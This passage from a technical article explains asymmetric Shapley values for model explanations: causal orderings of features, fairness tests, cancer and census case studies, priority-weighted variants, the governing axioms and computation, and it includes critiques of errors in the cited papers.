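An analyst who knew about the hidden cause would not put X1 first, because neither feature is an ancestor of the other. But averaging over both orderings would still give X1 a conditional credit of 0.5.

A correct order doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose X1 causes X2, but raising X1 by 1 raises X2 by only 0.2, and a hidden common cause accounts for the remaining 0.3 of the association. X1 correctly comes first in the order, but its conditional credit is 2 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, while its causal credit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

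The conditional and causal value functions agree under a distal order if the order includes every ancestor relation and there are no hidden common causes. Each set of known features then contains all the causes of its members, so conditioning on the set never means inferring an absent cause from its effects. Heskes and colleagues prove a version that also covers groups of features that influence one another.

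van de Wiel and colleagues derive the credits for a linear model of a gene G and a disease state D, both with mean zero. The model is β1·G + β2·D, and the expected value of D given G is γ·G. With the gene first, the conditional credits are

φ(G) = (β1 + β2·γ)·G

φ(D) = β2·(D − γ·G)

The gene's credit is its direct effect plus its effect through the disease state, which matches the total effect in a standard mediation analysis. The disease state gets credit only for the part of its value that the gene doesn't predict. Setting β1 = 0, β2 = 2 and γ = 0.5 gives each a credit of 1, as above.

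The marginal credits in this example are β1·G and β2·D, whichever feature comes first. The same is true of any model that adds up one function per feature, the simplest kind of generalized additive model (GAM). If f(x) is a constant plus Σ g_j(x_j), then under the marginal value function

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = g_i(x_i) − E[ g_i(X_i) ]

The right-hand side doesn't contain S, so feature i contributes the same amount wherever it joins. If an analyst imposes an order on such a model but keeps the software's marginal default, the credits don't change. In a model with interactions, a feature's marginal contribution can depend on which others are already known, so Van de Wiel and colleagues go too far in saying that order makes no difference to marginal values in general.

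### Census income: sex before occupation

Frye and colleagues tested a distal order on a neural network that uses 12 features from the US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, including marital status, relationship, education and occupation, and allowed any order within each group. That leaves 4! × 8! = 967,680 of the 479,001,600 possible orderings, or one in 495.

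They computed three sets of global credits for the same network. The marginal credits showed a strong direct dependence on marital status, more than on relationship. Those two features are so closely correlated that their symmetric conditional credits were equal. Sex received a relatively small symmetric credit, but when the four ancestors came first it received the largest credit, about 3% of the accuracy. The network was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common class, so 3% is a substantial share of what the features can add.

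Sex receives more credit because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. Placing sex before these features credits it with the information it shares with them. The credits of the four ancestors sum to the accuracy the model gains from those four features alone, whatever their order within the group.

Moving ancestors to the front raises their credits or leaves them unchanged when features are redundant, as they are here. But a feature that is informative only in combination with later ones loses credit by going first. Frye and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that moving ancestors to the front never lowers their credits.

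The result shows that the network's predictions vary with sex, directly or through other features. It doesn't show which of those routes are unfair.

### Admissions: department before gender

Frye and colleagues separate fair from unfair routes using a definition from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). A variable is "resolving" if people accept its influence on the outcome as fair even though a sensitive attribute, such as gender, affects it. An outcome exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path leads to it from the sensitive attribute without passing through a resolving variable. For example, department choice might be resolving in university admissions, where women and men may apply to different departments and some departments are harder to get into.

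The test puts the resolving variable before the sensitive attribute, in this case department before gender. Gender's credit is then the accuracy it adds once the department is known. This is a variant of the proximate order, and it reverses the order in the census experiment, where sex came before everything it might influence. If gender came first in the admissions model, its credit would include the effect of department choice and would be nonzero even if the process were fair.

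Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of admissions data with gender, department and a test score. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men apply to department 1, which the paper describes as more competitive. In the "fair" data, admission depends only on score and department. In the "unfair" data, it also depends on unrecorded referrals, which two-thirds of men and one-third of women have. They trained a neural network on each dataset. When department came before gender in the order, gender's credit vanished for the fair data but not the unfair data. The symmetric credits were generally nonzero for all three features in both cases, so they could not be used to tell the two datasets apart.

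The printed formulas don't match the admission rates given in the text. For the fair data, the formula is

P(admission) = σ(score + 2·department − 1)

where σ is the logistic function. The plus sign makes department 1 easier to get into. Averaged over the normally distributed scores, it admits about 70% of its applicants and department 0 about 30%. That means 62% of women and 38% of men get in, whereas the text gives 62% for men and 38% for women. Changing the last two terms to −2·department + 1 produces the stated rates.

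The formula for the unfair data has the same problem. As printed, it gives admission rates of about 55% for women and 45% for men, but the stated rates are 36% and 64%. Reversing the department effect while keeping the overall admission rate at one half gives 34% and 66%, so a sign error explains most of the discrepancy. The error doesn't undermine the test, because in the fair data gender affects admission only through department, whichever sign is used.

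Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. Suppose every applicant chooses either engineering or economics, and half of the women and half of the men have a strong background in mathematics, which the data don't record. Among men, 80% apply to engineering whatever their background. Among women, 80% of those with a strong background apply to engineering, and 20% of the rest. Both departments admit 70% of applicants with a strong background and 30% of the rest, regardless of gender. The admission rates are then:

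| | Engineering | Economics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Men | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Gender influences only the choice of department here, but it still helps predict admission once the department is known, because department is a collider affected by both gender and mathematical background. Among applicants to engineering, 80% of the women and 50% of the men have a strong background. An accurate model of admission from gender and department will learn the rates in the table. For a woman applying to engineering, the ordered attribution then credits her gender with about 7 percentage points.

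That credit is faithful to the model, which does use gender, but it wrongly suggests that the admissions process discriminates. The test can also miss real discrimination. If engineering cut every woman's chance of admission by 12 percentage points, women and men would be admitted there at the same rate, so the department's figures would not show the bias.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* proves that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the observed data can determine in general whether the best possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are specified. A conditional credit computed from that predictor is such a criterion, so the ordered test is not by itself the "unambiguous test" for unfair discrimination that Frye and colleagues describe. Additional causal assumptions can make the question answerable, and anyone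 using the test needs to state them, including that department and admission have no hidden common cause.

### Colorectal cancer: genes before disease stage

In the colorectal cancer study, van de Wiel and colleagues trained a random forest on 676 of the 845 patients and tested it on the other 169. The model's inputs were the expression of 500 genes, two summaries derived from gene expression, tumour stage, gender, age and tumour site. They measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk (0.5 for random guessing).

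The full model scored 0.754, and a version without the gene variables scored 0.731. The attribution assigns genes more importance than this small drop suggests, especially when genes are placed before stage.

| Contribution to the C-index | Symmetric | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Gender, age and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |
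| Total | 0.754 | 0.754 |

Genes lead in both columns, so the order widens the gap without changing the ranking. In a linear model fitted to the same data, the order reverses the ranking of genes and stage. The symmetric calculation gives genes 0.075 and stage 0.118, while putting genes first gives genes 0.143 and stage 0.058. But the linear model was the weakest of the three models compared, with a C-index of 0.710.

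Some of the increase in credit for genes comes from how the researchers built the inputs. One of the two gene summaries is a prediction of tumour stage from gene expression, which they added partly to capture the relation between genes and stage. Its credit rose from 0.025 to 0.048, more than half of the total increase for genes. This is consistent with the purpose of the order, which is to give genes credit for the information they share with stage.

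The study also simulates a case where the ranking reverses. A gene affects the outcome directly and through a disease state, whose effect is quadratic. The model also includes two other variables and explains 88% of the variance on test data. The gene and the disease state receive the following shares.

| Share of variance explained | Gene | Disease state |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all orderings | 0.11 | 0.66 |
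| Conditional, all orderings | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Conditional, gene first | 0.48 | 0.26 |

In the symmetric conditional calculation, the disease state is twice as important as the gene. Putting the gene first nearly reverses that ratio. This order is correct because the simulated gene affects the disease state, but we can't confirm that from the calculation, just as we couldn't for the copied feature.

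Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting their credits causally without further assumptions. They chose the ordered conditional method over causal Shapley values because causal Shapley values require knowing why genes, age and the other variables are correlated, which clinical researchers often don't know. The ordered method needs less causal knowledge but supports only weaker causal claims.

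### Partial knowledge, ties and weighted orders

An order can specify anything from a single root cause to a complete ranking. If only one root cause is known, that feature goes first and the rest follow in any order. A complete ranking allows only one ordering. Between these extremes, many features have no fixed order relative to each other.

Leaving two features unordered still affects their credits. Suppose the linear gene model has a third feature C, with coefficient β3 and correlation ρ with both the gene and the disease state. If the only constraint is that the gene precedes the disease state, the gene comes before C in two of the three allowed orderings. The gene's credit therefore includes ⅔·β3·ρ·G for the information it carries about C, even if it doesn't affect C.

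A tie in the order also does not record why the tied features are correlated. The analyst must state that reason to compute the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, but the conditional value function does not use it.

Arranging features in layers can impose more of an order than the analyst knows. In the three-feature bike example, putting season and weekend in the first layer and temperature in the second rules out the ordering season, temperature, weekend. This changes the credits for season, temperature and weekend from 31, 32 and 15 to 31.5, 33 and 13.5, even though the analyst has no new information about weekends. If a feature's position is unknown, it is better to leave it unconstrained than to put it in a layer for convenience.

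Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, add preferences to these strict precedences. Each feature k has a positive weight λ(k), and a larger weight makes the feature tend to come later. Let M_t contain those of the first t features that could stand last among them without breaking a precedence. The probability of an allowed ordering π is proportional to

Π over t = 1, …, n of [ λ(π_t) × |M_t| / Σ over k in M_t of λ(k) ]

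where π_t is the feature in position t. Orderings that break a precedence have probability zero. With equal weights, every factor is 1, so all allowed orderings are equally likely.

In the bike example, raising the weekend's weight to 3 and leaving the others at 1 gives the three allowed orderings probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, in the order listed in the table. The weekend's credit rises from 15 to 16.5 because it contributes more once the other features are known. A larger weight therefore changes which features are likely to be known already when a feature is evaluated, which doesn't necessarily reduce that feature's credit.

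The weights make the most sense for valuing training data, which the paper also studies, because someone might want to evaluate copied or untrustworthy examples after the originals. A feature's weight has no obvious causal meaning. Lee and colleagues suggest varying one weight at a time, which they call priority sweeping, to see how sensitive the credits are to it.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, penalize broken precedences instead of forbidding them. A number ω(i,j) ≥ 0 gives the strength of the claim that i should precede j. The violation V(π) of an ordering is the sum of ω(i,j) over all pairs in which j comes before i. If all features have equal weights, the probability of an ordering is proportional to

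exp( −β × V(π) )

where β ≥ 0 sets the overall strength of the penalty. At β = 0, all orderings are equally likely. As β grows, the ordering settles on those with the smallest total violation, which are the allowed orderings if the precedences contain no cycle. A cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, no longer makes the calculation impossible, because every ordering still has a finite penalty.

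The full definition also includes the weights λ. Let S_t be the first t features, and let c_t(k) be the sum of ω(k,j) over all j in S_t, which is the penalty for placing k last among them. The probability of π is then proportional to the product over t of

[ λ(π_t)·exp(−β·c_t(π_t)) / Σ λ(k)·exp(−β·c_t(k)) ] × Σ exp(−β·c_t(k))

with both sums over k in S_t.

For two features, the penalty can be set to match an expert's confidence in an order. If the expert is 90% sure that season comes before temperature, setting β × ω to ln 9, about 2.2, gives that order a probability of 90%. In the two-feature bike example, the credits become 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 for season and 32 for temperature. With more features the penalties interact, so the strength of one precedence no longer determines its probability by itself.

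The paper applies the method to 20 language models rather than to features. It takes the precedences from human preferences between pairs of models, which contain cycles. GPT-4's value rose from 1.26 without any priorities to 6.85 when the preferences had the strongest influence tested. Lee and colleagues leave the choice of β to the evaluator, since the data alone don't determine it. The method can tolerate a cycle, but it doesn't explain what causes it. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea may each worsen the other, and a penalty on orderings doesn't estimate either effect.

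### What a wrong order does

If X2 causes X1 in the f = 2·x2 example, the correct distal order puts X2 first and gives X1 nothing. An analyst who wrongly assumes that X1 causes X2 gives X1 half of the credit, although changing X1 would affect neither X2 nor the output. Frye and colleagues advise using causal information only after a domain expert has verified it, because incorrect relationships would negate the method's benefits.

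As the test-strip example from Martin and Haufe showed, analysts need to verify both the order among the features and whether the target causes them.

Errors in some precedences matter more than errors in others. Lee and colleagues repeated the census analysis with the four-ancestors-first order and with a more detailed graph that included relations an AI system suggested, such as education before occupation. The credits changed noticeably. They then altered the detailed graph one arrow at a time, deleting each of 12 arrows and adding each of 20 others. Most of these changes shifted the vector of credits by less than 5% of its length, but a few arrows and the deletions that split the graph into two halves had visibly larger effects.

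These tests cover missing and extra arrows, but a reversed arrow can cause larger errors. In the two-feature bike example, deleting "season before temperature" lowers season's credit from 30 to 20, while reversing it lowers the credit to 10. An analyst who is unsure which feature comes first can compute the credit under both orders and report the range.

Using a full causal graph doesn't remove this dependence on assumptions. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their do-Shapley estimates are sensitive to errors in the graph and that errors in the fitted model of the data can carry over into the credits.

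## Formal properties kept and lost under an order

An asymmetric Shapley value averages the same marginal contributions as the symmetric one but weights the orderings differently. Efficiency, linearity and the null-feature property hold within every ordering, so they hold for any choice of weights. Symmetry depends on weighting the orderings equally, so it does not hold for every choice of weights. Without symmetry, the remaining axioms no longer determine a unique attribution.

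### The axioms on two features

Let p be the probability that season comes before temperature in the two-feature bike example. The credits are 30p + 10(1 − p) for season and 30p + 50(1 − p) for temperature. They sum to 60 for every p, so efficiency holds.

We can check linearity with a second model that has the same average prediction of 100. It predicts 120 given only the season, 110 given only the temperature and 140 given both. With season first, each feature gets a credit of 20, compared with 30 in the original model. A third model that averages the predictions of these two has an expected output of 125 given only the season, 130 given only the temperature and 150 given both. With season first, each feature gets a credit of 25, which is the average of its credits in the first two models, as linearity requires.

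Linearity holds only if all the models share one order. Suppose an analyst instead puts first whichever feature has the larger effect on its own in each model. Temperature then comes first in the original model (credits of 10 for season and 50 for temperature), season in the second (20 and 20), and temperature in the averaged model (20 and 30). Averaging the credits from the first two models gives 15 and 35 rather than 20 and 30, so linearity fails. An order based on knowledge about the world avoids this problem.

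The null-feature property is kept under an order. If learning feature 2 never changes v, then v({2}) = v(∅) and v({1,2}) = v({1}), so feature 2 contributes zero whether it joins first or last, and any average of these two contributions is zero.

Symmetry fails in the copied-feature example. Under the conditional value function, X1 and X2 add the same amount to every set, but putting X1 first gives them credits of ½ and 0. Symmetry still holds only for features whose names can be exchanged without changing the probability of any ordering. Age and sex met this condition in the census experiment, where both belonged to the group of four ancestors. In the three-feature bike example, season and weekend do not meet it even though no order is fixed between them, because season comes first in two of the three allowed orderings.

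### Who receives each dividend

Dividends show exactly what an order does to the credits. Every value function is a sum of them:

v(S) − v(∅) = Σ over non-empty sets T inside S of m(T)

Suppose feature i joins a set P of earlier features. The sum for P ∪ {i} contains all the dividends in the sum for P, plus those of the sets that consist of i and members of P. These are the sets in which i is the last member to arrive. The marginal contribution of i is therefore the sum of m(T) over all sets T in which i comes last. Averaging over the orderings turns "i comes last" into a probability:

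φ(i) = Σ over sets T containing i of m(T) × P(i comes last in T)

If all orderings are equally likely, each member of a set T comes last with probability 1/|T|, which gives the equal split of the symmetric Shapley value. In a single fixed ordering, the last member of each set receives that set's whole dividend. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, uses this fact to connect the Shapley value with other ways of sharing dividends.

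The three-feature bike example, which has three equally likely orderings, provides a check. The last three columns show the probability that each feature comes last in the set.

| Set | Dividend | Season | Temperature | Weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weekend | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Season, temperature | −20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Season, weekend | 3 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |
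| Temperature, weekend; and all three | 3 together | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Credit | 78 | 31 | 32 | 15 |

The credits match those in the previous section. The table also shows why we didn't need the expected prediction given temperature and weekend to calculate them. We would need it only to separate the dividend of that pair from the dividend of all three features. Season is never the last of the three, so both dividends always go to the same feature and the credits depend only on their sum.

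A negative dividend means redundancy and a positive one means synergy, so the last feature in a set loses credit for the set's redundancy and gains credit for its synergy. With season first, temperature gets the whole −20 dividend and season still gets 30. If the prediction given both features were 200 instead of 160, the pair's dividend would be +20, and season would get 30 if it came first and 50 if it came last. Putting a root cause (here an upstream feature) first keeps it from losing credit to its consequences, but also denies it credit for any synergy with them. In XOR, the joint dividend is the only credit to assign, so a root cause placed first gets none.

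### From one attribution to a family

Every asymmetric Shapley value satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-feature property. Other rules satisfy them too, although Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric Shapley values "uniquely satisfy" them.

With two features, linearity lets us handle each dividend separately. Feature 2 is null in a game where only m({1}) is nonzero, so feature 1 receives that dividend, and likewise for m({2}). In the remaining game, which is worth 1 only when both features are known, efficiency requires the two shares to sum to 1. Nothing in the three axioms restricts the shares further:

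φ(1) = m({1}) + a × m({1,2})

φ(2) = m({2}) + (1 − a) × m({1,2})

For an asymmetric Shapley value, a is the probability that feature 1 comes last, so it lies between 0 and 1. But a = 2 also satisfies the three axioms. In the bike example, a = 2 gives season a credit of 30 − 40 = −10 and temperature a credit of 50 + 20 = 70. The credits still sum to 60, but season gets negative credit even though learning the season raises the expected prediction in both orders, so no distribution over orderings can produce this result.

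The missing requirement is monotonicity, which means that if adding a feature never lowers v, no feature may receive negative credit. Adding a feature never lowers v in the game worth 1 only when both features are known, so both a and 1 − a must be at least zero. In *Probabilistic values for games*, Weber (1988) examined what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. Lee and colleagues state his theorem in the paper on priority-aware values: a rule satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-feature property and monotonicity if and only if it averages marginal contributions over some distribution of orderings.

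Monotonicity matters for model explanations even though adding a feature often lowers v when v is the expected output for one row. Linearity makes the shares of each dividend the same in every game, so a restriction on those shares derived from games where adding a feature never lowers v also applies to games where it does.

Weber's approach starts with a broader class, the probabilistic values. Each feature has its own probabilities for the sets it might join, and those of different features need not fit together. With two features, let q1 and q2 be the probabilities that features 1 and 2 join the empty set:

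φ(1) = q1 × [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + (1 − q1) × [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

φ(2) = q2 × [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + (1 − q2) × [ v({1,2}) − v({1}) ]

The coefficient of v({1}) in the sum of the credits is q1 + q2 − 1. Efficiency requires v({1}) to cancel out, so q1 + q2 = 1, and the two numbers can serve as the probabilities of the two orderings. Weber proved that efficiency has the same effect for any number of features. *Variations on the Shapley value* (Monderer and Samet, 2002) surveys this and other families of rules that result from changing Shapley's axioms or the class of games.

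*How to share when context matters* (Billot and Thisse, 2005) characterizes Möbius values, the wider family of attributions required to satisfy only efficiency, additivity and the null-feature property. Each is described by a "sharing system", which lists the shares for every set. *Comment on "How to share when context matters"* (Dehez, 2026) reports errors in that article, but the two-feature calculation above confirms that the three axioms alone allow attributions that don't come from random orders.

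With three or more features, keeping every share between 0 and 1 doesn't rule out negative credit in a game whose value never falls as features are added. Suppose a rule gives the whole dividend of {A, B} to B, the whole dividend of {A, B, C} to A, and half the dividend of {A, C} to each member. No distribution over orderings produces these shares, because A can't come last of the three without coming after B, which would give A part of the {A, B} dividend. Now take a game worth 1 once A is known together with B or C, and 0 otherwise. Its dividends are 1 for {A, B}, 1 for {A, C} and −1 for {A, B, C}, so A's credit is 0 + ½ − 1 = −½. Dehez shows that forbidding negative credit only in games without negative dividends keeps the shares between 0 and 1, while forbidding it in every game whose value never falls leaves only the random-order values.

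Each distribution over orders gives one attribution rule, but with four or more features, different distributions can give the same rule. For example, choosing between the orders 1234 and 2143 with equal probability gives the same credits for every value function as choosing equally between 1243 and 2134. In both cases, features 1 and 2 fill the first two places in either order, and features 3 and 4 fill the last two in either order. The distributions differ only in which order of the first pair goes with which order of the second. This doesn't affect the credits, because a feature's marginal contribution depends on which features came before it, not on their order.

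Frye and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the uniqueness statement, because their attributions have the three properties. But the statement cannot justify a particular order, because causes first, effects first and a uniform average all satisfy the same axioms, including monotonicity.

### Weights and precedence constraints

Game theorists have narrowed the family in two main ways. Weighted Shapley values, for which Kalai and Samet published axioms in 1987, give each feature a positive weight and split every dividend in proportion to the weights of the set's members. If season has weight 1 and temperature weight 3, temperature gets three-quarters of the −20 and the credits are 25 and 35. An equivalent procedure builds the ordering from last to first, picking each feature from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight.

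Raising temperature's weight from 1 to 3 lowered its credit from 40 to 35, which may surprise readers who treat weights as importance. Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with noticing this in 1968. A larger weight is guaranteed to help a feature only in games where no feature's marginal contribution shrinks as more features become known. When features are redundant, a larger weight can give the feature a larger share of the reduction in credit caused by their overlap.

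As season's weight approaches zero, season almost always comes first and the credits approach the distal values of 30 and 30. When several weights approach zero together, the result depends on how fast each one shrinks, and setting them all to zero leaves the order among those features undefined.

Precedence constraints rule out orderings instead of weighting features. Lee and colleagues attribute the uniform average over allowed orderings to Faigle and Kern (1992), and Frye and colleagues' distal values use the same distribution. This average is generally not a weighted Shapley value. With fixed weights, two features share the dividend of every set that contains both in the same ratio. In the bike table, season and weekend split their pair's dividend ⅓ to ⅔, but season gets nothing from the set of all three.

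Lee and colleagues add an axiom called maximal support to characterize the rules that obey precedence constraints. It applies to any set T that contains every required predecessor of its members. In a game worth 1 once all members of T are known, and 0 before that, a feature gets no credit if another member of T must come after it. Season must come before temperature, so temperature gets the pair's entire dividend.

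By the dividend formula, a feature's credit in this game is its probability of coming last in T. If only allowed orderings have positive probability, a feature that another member of T must follow never comes last and gets no credit, so maximal support holds. Conversely, suppose an ordering with positive probability places feature j before one of its required predecessors. Let T contain j and all its required predecessors, and let k be the predecessor that appears latest in that ordering. Then k comes last in T and receives some credit although j is supposed to follow it, which violates maximal support. A method that satisfies the four axioms of Weber's theorem therefore also satisfies maximal support exactly when every ordering with positive probability is allowed.

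An analyst who requires causes to come first thus implicitly accepts the maximal support axiom. Root causes get little credit for synergy because of that requirement, not because of estimation error, so more data won't change it. An analyst who thinks season deserves part of what season and temperature reveal together has to reject the axiom and allow some orderings that put temperature first, as Lee and colleagues' generalized version does.

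Maximal support determines which orderings may count but not their probabilities. Suppose we build an ordering of the three bike features from last to first, choosing at each step with equal probability among the remaining features that could come last. Temperature and weekend each come last with probability ½. If weekend is last, the other two have only one allowed order. If temperature is last, season and weekend can come in either order. The three allowed orderings therefore have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, and the credits for season, temperature and weekend are 30.75, 31.5 and 15.75, compared with 31, 32 and 15 under a uniform distribution. Both versions satisfy all five axioms. Lee and colleagues require the uniform version directly through their axiom of equal-weight uniformity, which makes the distribution uniform whenever the features' weights are equal.

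### The prefix rule

In a fixed order, the credits of the first k features sum to

v(first k features) − v(∅)

Efficiency holds for the first k features in the order, so their credits sum to the expected prediction given those features minus the average prediction. With the order season, weekend, temperature, for example, the first two credits are 30 and 15, which sum to 45. The expected prediction given season and weekend is 145, which is 45 above the average.

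The rule also applies to a group of features that always come first, in any order among themselves, such as the four ancestors in the census experiment. It fails if other features can come between the group's members. In the three-feature example, season and temperature have a combined credit of 63 but together raise the expected prediction by only 60, because weekend sometimes joins before one of them.

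Frye and colleagues use this property for feature selection. If v measures accuracy, the credits of the first k features add up to the accuracy gained from those features alone, so an analyst can estimate how well a smaller feature set would do without retraining the model. The quality of the estimate depends on the value function. The conditional version can approximate a retrained model if the original model has learned the relevant probabilities, as with the LSD survey in the section on value functions.

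The rule also limits the damage from some ordering mistakes. Errors among the later features can't change any of the first k credits, and exchanging two neighbours i and j changes only their own credits. If P contains the features before them, letting i go first instead of j raises i's credit by

v(P ∪ {i}) + v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P) − v(P ∪ {i,j})

and lowers j's by the same amount. For season and temperature this is 130 + 150 − 100 − 160 = 20. Someone who is unsure about one pair of neighbours can calculate in advance how much credit is at stake. If the difference is zero, their order doesn't matter for this prediction.

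### What a zero credit means

The null-feature property applies to the value function v, not to the model's code. An input the code never reads can therefore receive credit, and the only input it reads can receive none, as in the copied-feature example.

A feature is null exactly when every dividend of a set containing it is zero. Its credit is zero whenever those dividends, each weighted by the probability that the feature comes last in that set, add up to zero. This can happen in two ways without the feature being null.

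One is cancellation. Suppose the bike model's expected prediction is 100 with no features known, 110 given the season, 150 given the temperature and 140 given both. Season's distal credit is 10 because learning it first raises the prediction by 10, and its proximate credit is −10 because learning it last lowers the prediction by 10. Its symmetric credit, the average of the two, is zero. Causal Shapley values allow such cancellation because learning more features can lower the expected output, though *Null importance* doesn't claim that it is common.

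Under the paper's lemma, a causally irrelevant feature gets zero causal credit. The lemma requires that setting the feature changes nothing, whichever other features are already set. Its displayed condition covers only setting the feature by itself, which is too weak. In an XOR of two independent inputs, setting either one alone leaves the expected output at ½, but both receive symmetric credit.

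The other way to get a zero is specific to orders. A fixed order evaluates each feature against just one set of earlier features, so it can miss a contribution that would appear with a different set. This happens even if v never falls and cancellation is impossible. *Null importance* gives the example of a chain where X1 causes X2, X2 causes X3, and X3 causes Y, with independent noise added at each step. X1 and all the noise terms have variance 1, and v is the share of Y's variance that the best possible predictor explains. Alone, X1, X2 and X3 explain 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, but once X3 is known, the other two add nothing.

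| Orderings | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 8% | 21% | 46% | 75% |
| Causes first | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Effects first | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

X1 is irrelevant in the sense that it adds nothing to a predictor that already has X3, but it still influences Y and carries information about it. The test of whether a predictor can do without a feature is the feature's contribution when added after all the others, so X1's symmetric credit of 8% does not settle that question. Here the effects-first order puts X1 last, so its zero credit means that a predictor with the other two features loses nothing without it. The same zero would be seriously misleading as evidence that X1 has no effect on Y.

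A zero is even weaker evidence when the value function is conditional and explains a single row's prediction. The values in the season example could be conditional expectations, and season clearly carries information about the output in that case. To show that a feature is null in v, an analyst needs to check its individual contributions, not just their average. *Null importance* describes an alternative, MinShap, which measures how much a feature improves prediction when added to each set of other features and takes the smallest improvement. A score of zero then means the feature adds nothing once all the others are known, provided that a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. XOR violates this assumption as well.

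### An impossibility result for efficient, linear attributions

Nonzero credits can also be uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, attribution methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear can be no better than random guessing for some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

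The argument for this result needs a stronger form of linearity than Shapley's axiom. In a model that adds up one function per feature, each feature's credit must depend only on its own function. Shapley's linearity axiom doesn't guarantee this. For example, a method could credit feature 1 with the model's slope in x1 and feature 2 with the rest of the total. That method is efficient and linear, but it reveals the slope exactly.

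Asymmetric Shapley values meet this condition under the marginal value function, as the formula for additive models in the previous section shows. They generally don't meet it under the conditional or causal value function, because a feature also gets credit for the information it carries about other features or for its effect on them. The theorem in this form therefore doesn't cover asymmetric Shapley values under those two value functions.

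They have the same weakness anyway. Let X1 be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let X2 be an independent feature that neither of the following models uses:

f(x) = x1

g(x) = 2·x1 − 4·x1³

Both models have an average output of zero, and both return ½ when x1 = ½. Since the features are independent, all three value functions agree, and every order credits ½ to X1 and 0 to X2 for both models. But the slope at that point is +1 for f and −1 for g.

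The problem remains when the features are dependent. The credits for one row use only f(x) and a finite number of averages over absent features. If those features vary continuously, a flexible enough model can reverse its slope near x and compensate elsewhere to keep all the averages the same. Changing the order only changes how the calculation combines these numbers. Running the model on the increased value is a better way to find out what a small increase does. At x1 = 0.51, f returns 0.51 and g returns about 0.49.

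## Computing the values

Asymmetric Shapley values are difficult to compute for two separate reasons. There can be many orderings, such as the 967,680 allowed in the census experiment, and the analyst has to estimate the value function v(S) for each set S from limited data. A faster way to handle the orderings does not improve a poor estimate of v(S).

### Replacing orderings by sets

A feature's marginal contribution depends only on which features come before it, so we can group orderings by that set of earlier features. A set is allowed if it contains every required predecessor of its members.

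Van de Wiel and colleagues illustrate this with a gene G that must precede a disease state D and a third feature C that can go anywhere. The allowed orderings are GDC, GCD and CGD. D joins after G alone in the first and after both G and C in the other two, so

φ(D) = ⅓ [ v({G,D}) − v({G}) ] + ⅔ [ v({G,C,D}) − v({G,C}) ]

The three-feature bike example has the same structure, with season as G, temperature as D and weekend as C. Temperature's credit is ⅓ × 30 + ⅔ × 33 = 32, as before.

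In general, let N(A) be the number of allowed orderings of the features in A. The weight on feature i joining S is

N(S) × N(all features except i and those in S) / N(all features)

For common structures, N is easy to count. A block of k unconstrained features has k! orderings. If one block must precede another, we multiply their counts. If a block of c features can go anywhere among n features in total, we multiply the count for the other features by the block's own count and by the number of ways to choose c positions out of n. Van de Wiel and colleagues work through an example with nine features: two genes in a fixed order, a disease state after both, and six free variables. These have 6! × 84 = 60,480 allowed orderings. If a free variable joins right after the genes, the disease state and three particular free variables, those six earlier features have 120 allowed orderings and the two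 later ones have 2, so the weight is 120 × 2 / 60,480, or 1/252.

With one gene, one disease state and 12 free variables, there are about 43.6 billion allowed orderings but only 12,288 allowed sets. Grouping features into ordered layers reduces the number of sets further. The census order, with four features before the other eight, allows 271 of the 4,096 sets. Olsen points out in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* that the size of the largest layer determines how fast the number of allowed sets grows.

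### Why the usual shortcut fails

When there are too many sets to list, software for symmetric values often uses KernelSHAP. It treats the credits as coefficients in a weighted regression that predicts v(S) from the features in S, where the weight on each set depends only on its size. Fitting the regression to all the sets gives the exact Shapley values, and a random sample of sets gives an approximation.

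Van de Wiel and colleagues note that this does not work for asymmetric values, whose weights also depend on which feature is joining. Dropping the forbidden sets from the regression is not enough, and in the three-feature bike example it gives season, temperature and weekend credits of 30, 33 and 15 instead of 31, 32 and 15. Both sets of credits sum to 78, so checking efficiency would not reveal the error.

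Under the prefix rule, if one feature must come before all the others, its credit must equal v of that feature alone minus v(∅). Checking this on a small example can reveal an error in a package's asymmetric option, and is worth doing before trusting the option.

Van de Wiel and colleagues propose an importance sampler instead. It draws an allowed ordering, cuts it at a random place, and takes the features before the cut as S. It weights each sampled set by the set's exact weight divided by the probability of drawing it. The last formula in their description multiplies by that probability, but the identity they start from requires division. They tested the sampler on 14 features with 10,000 sampled sets and v(S) = 1 for every S, so each feature's weights should have summed to 1. Most of the estimated sums were within 3% of 1.

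A 3% error in the weights is applied to the whole of v(S), so if v(S) is about 100 rentals, the error is about 3 rentals, or a fifth of the weekend's credit. Subtracting the average output from every v(S) first makes the error smaller. Sampling complete orderings avoids the problem, because the credits then add up exactly within each ordering.

### Graphs that make the calculation easier

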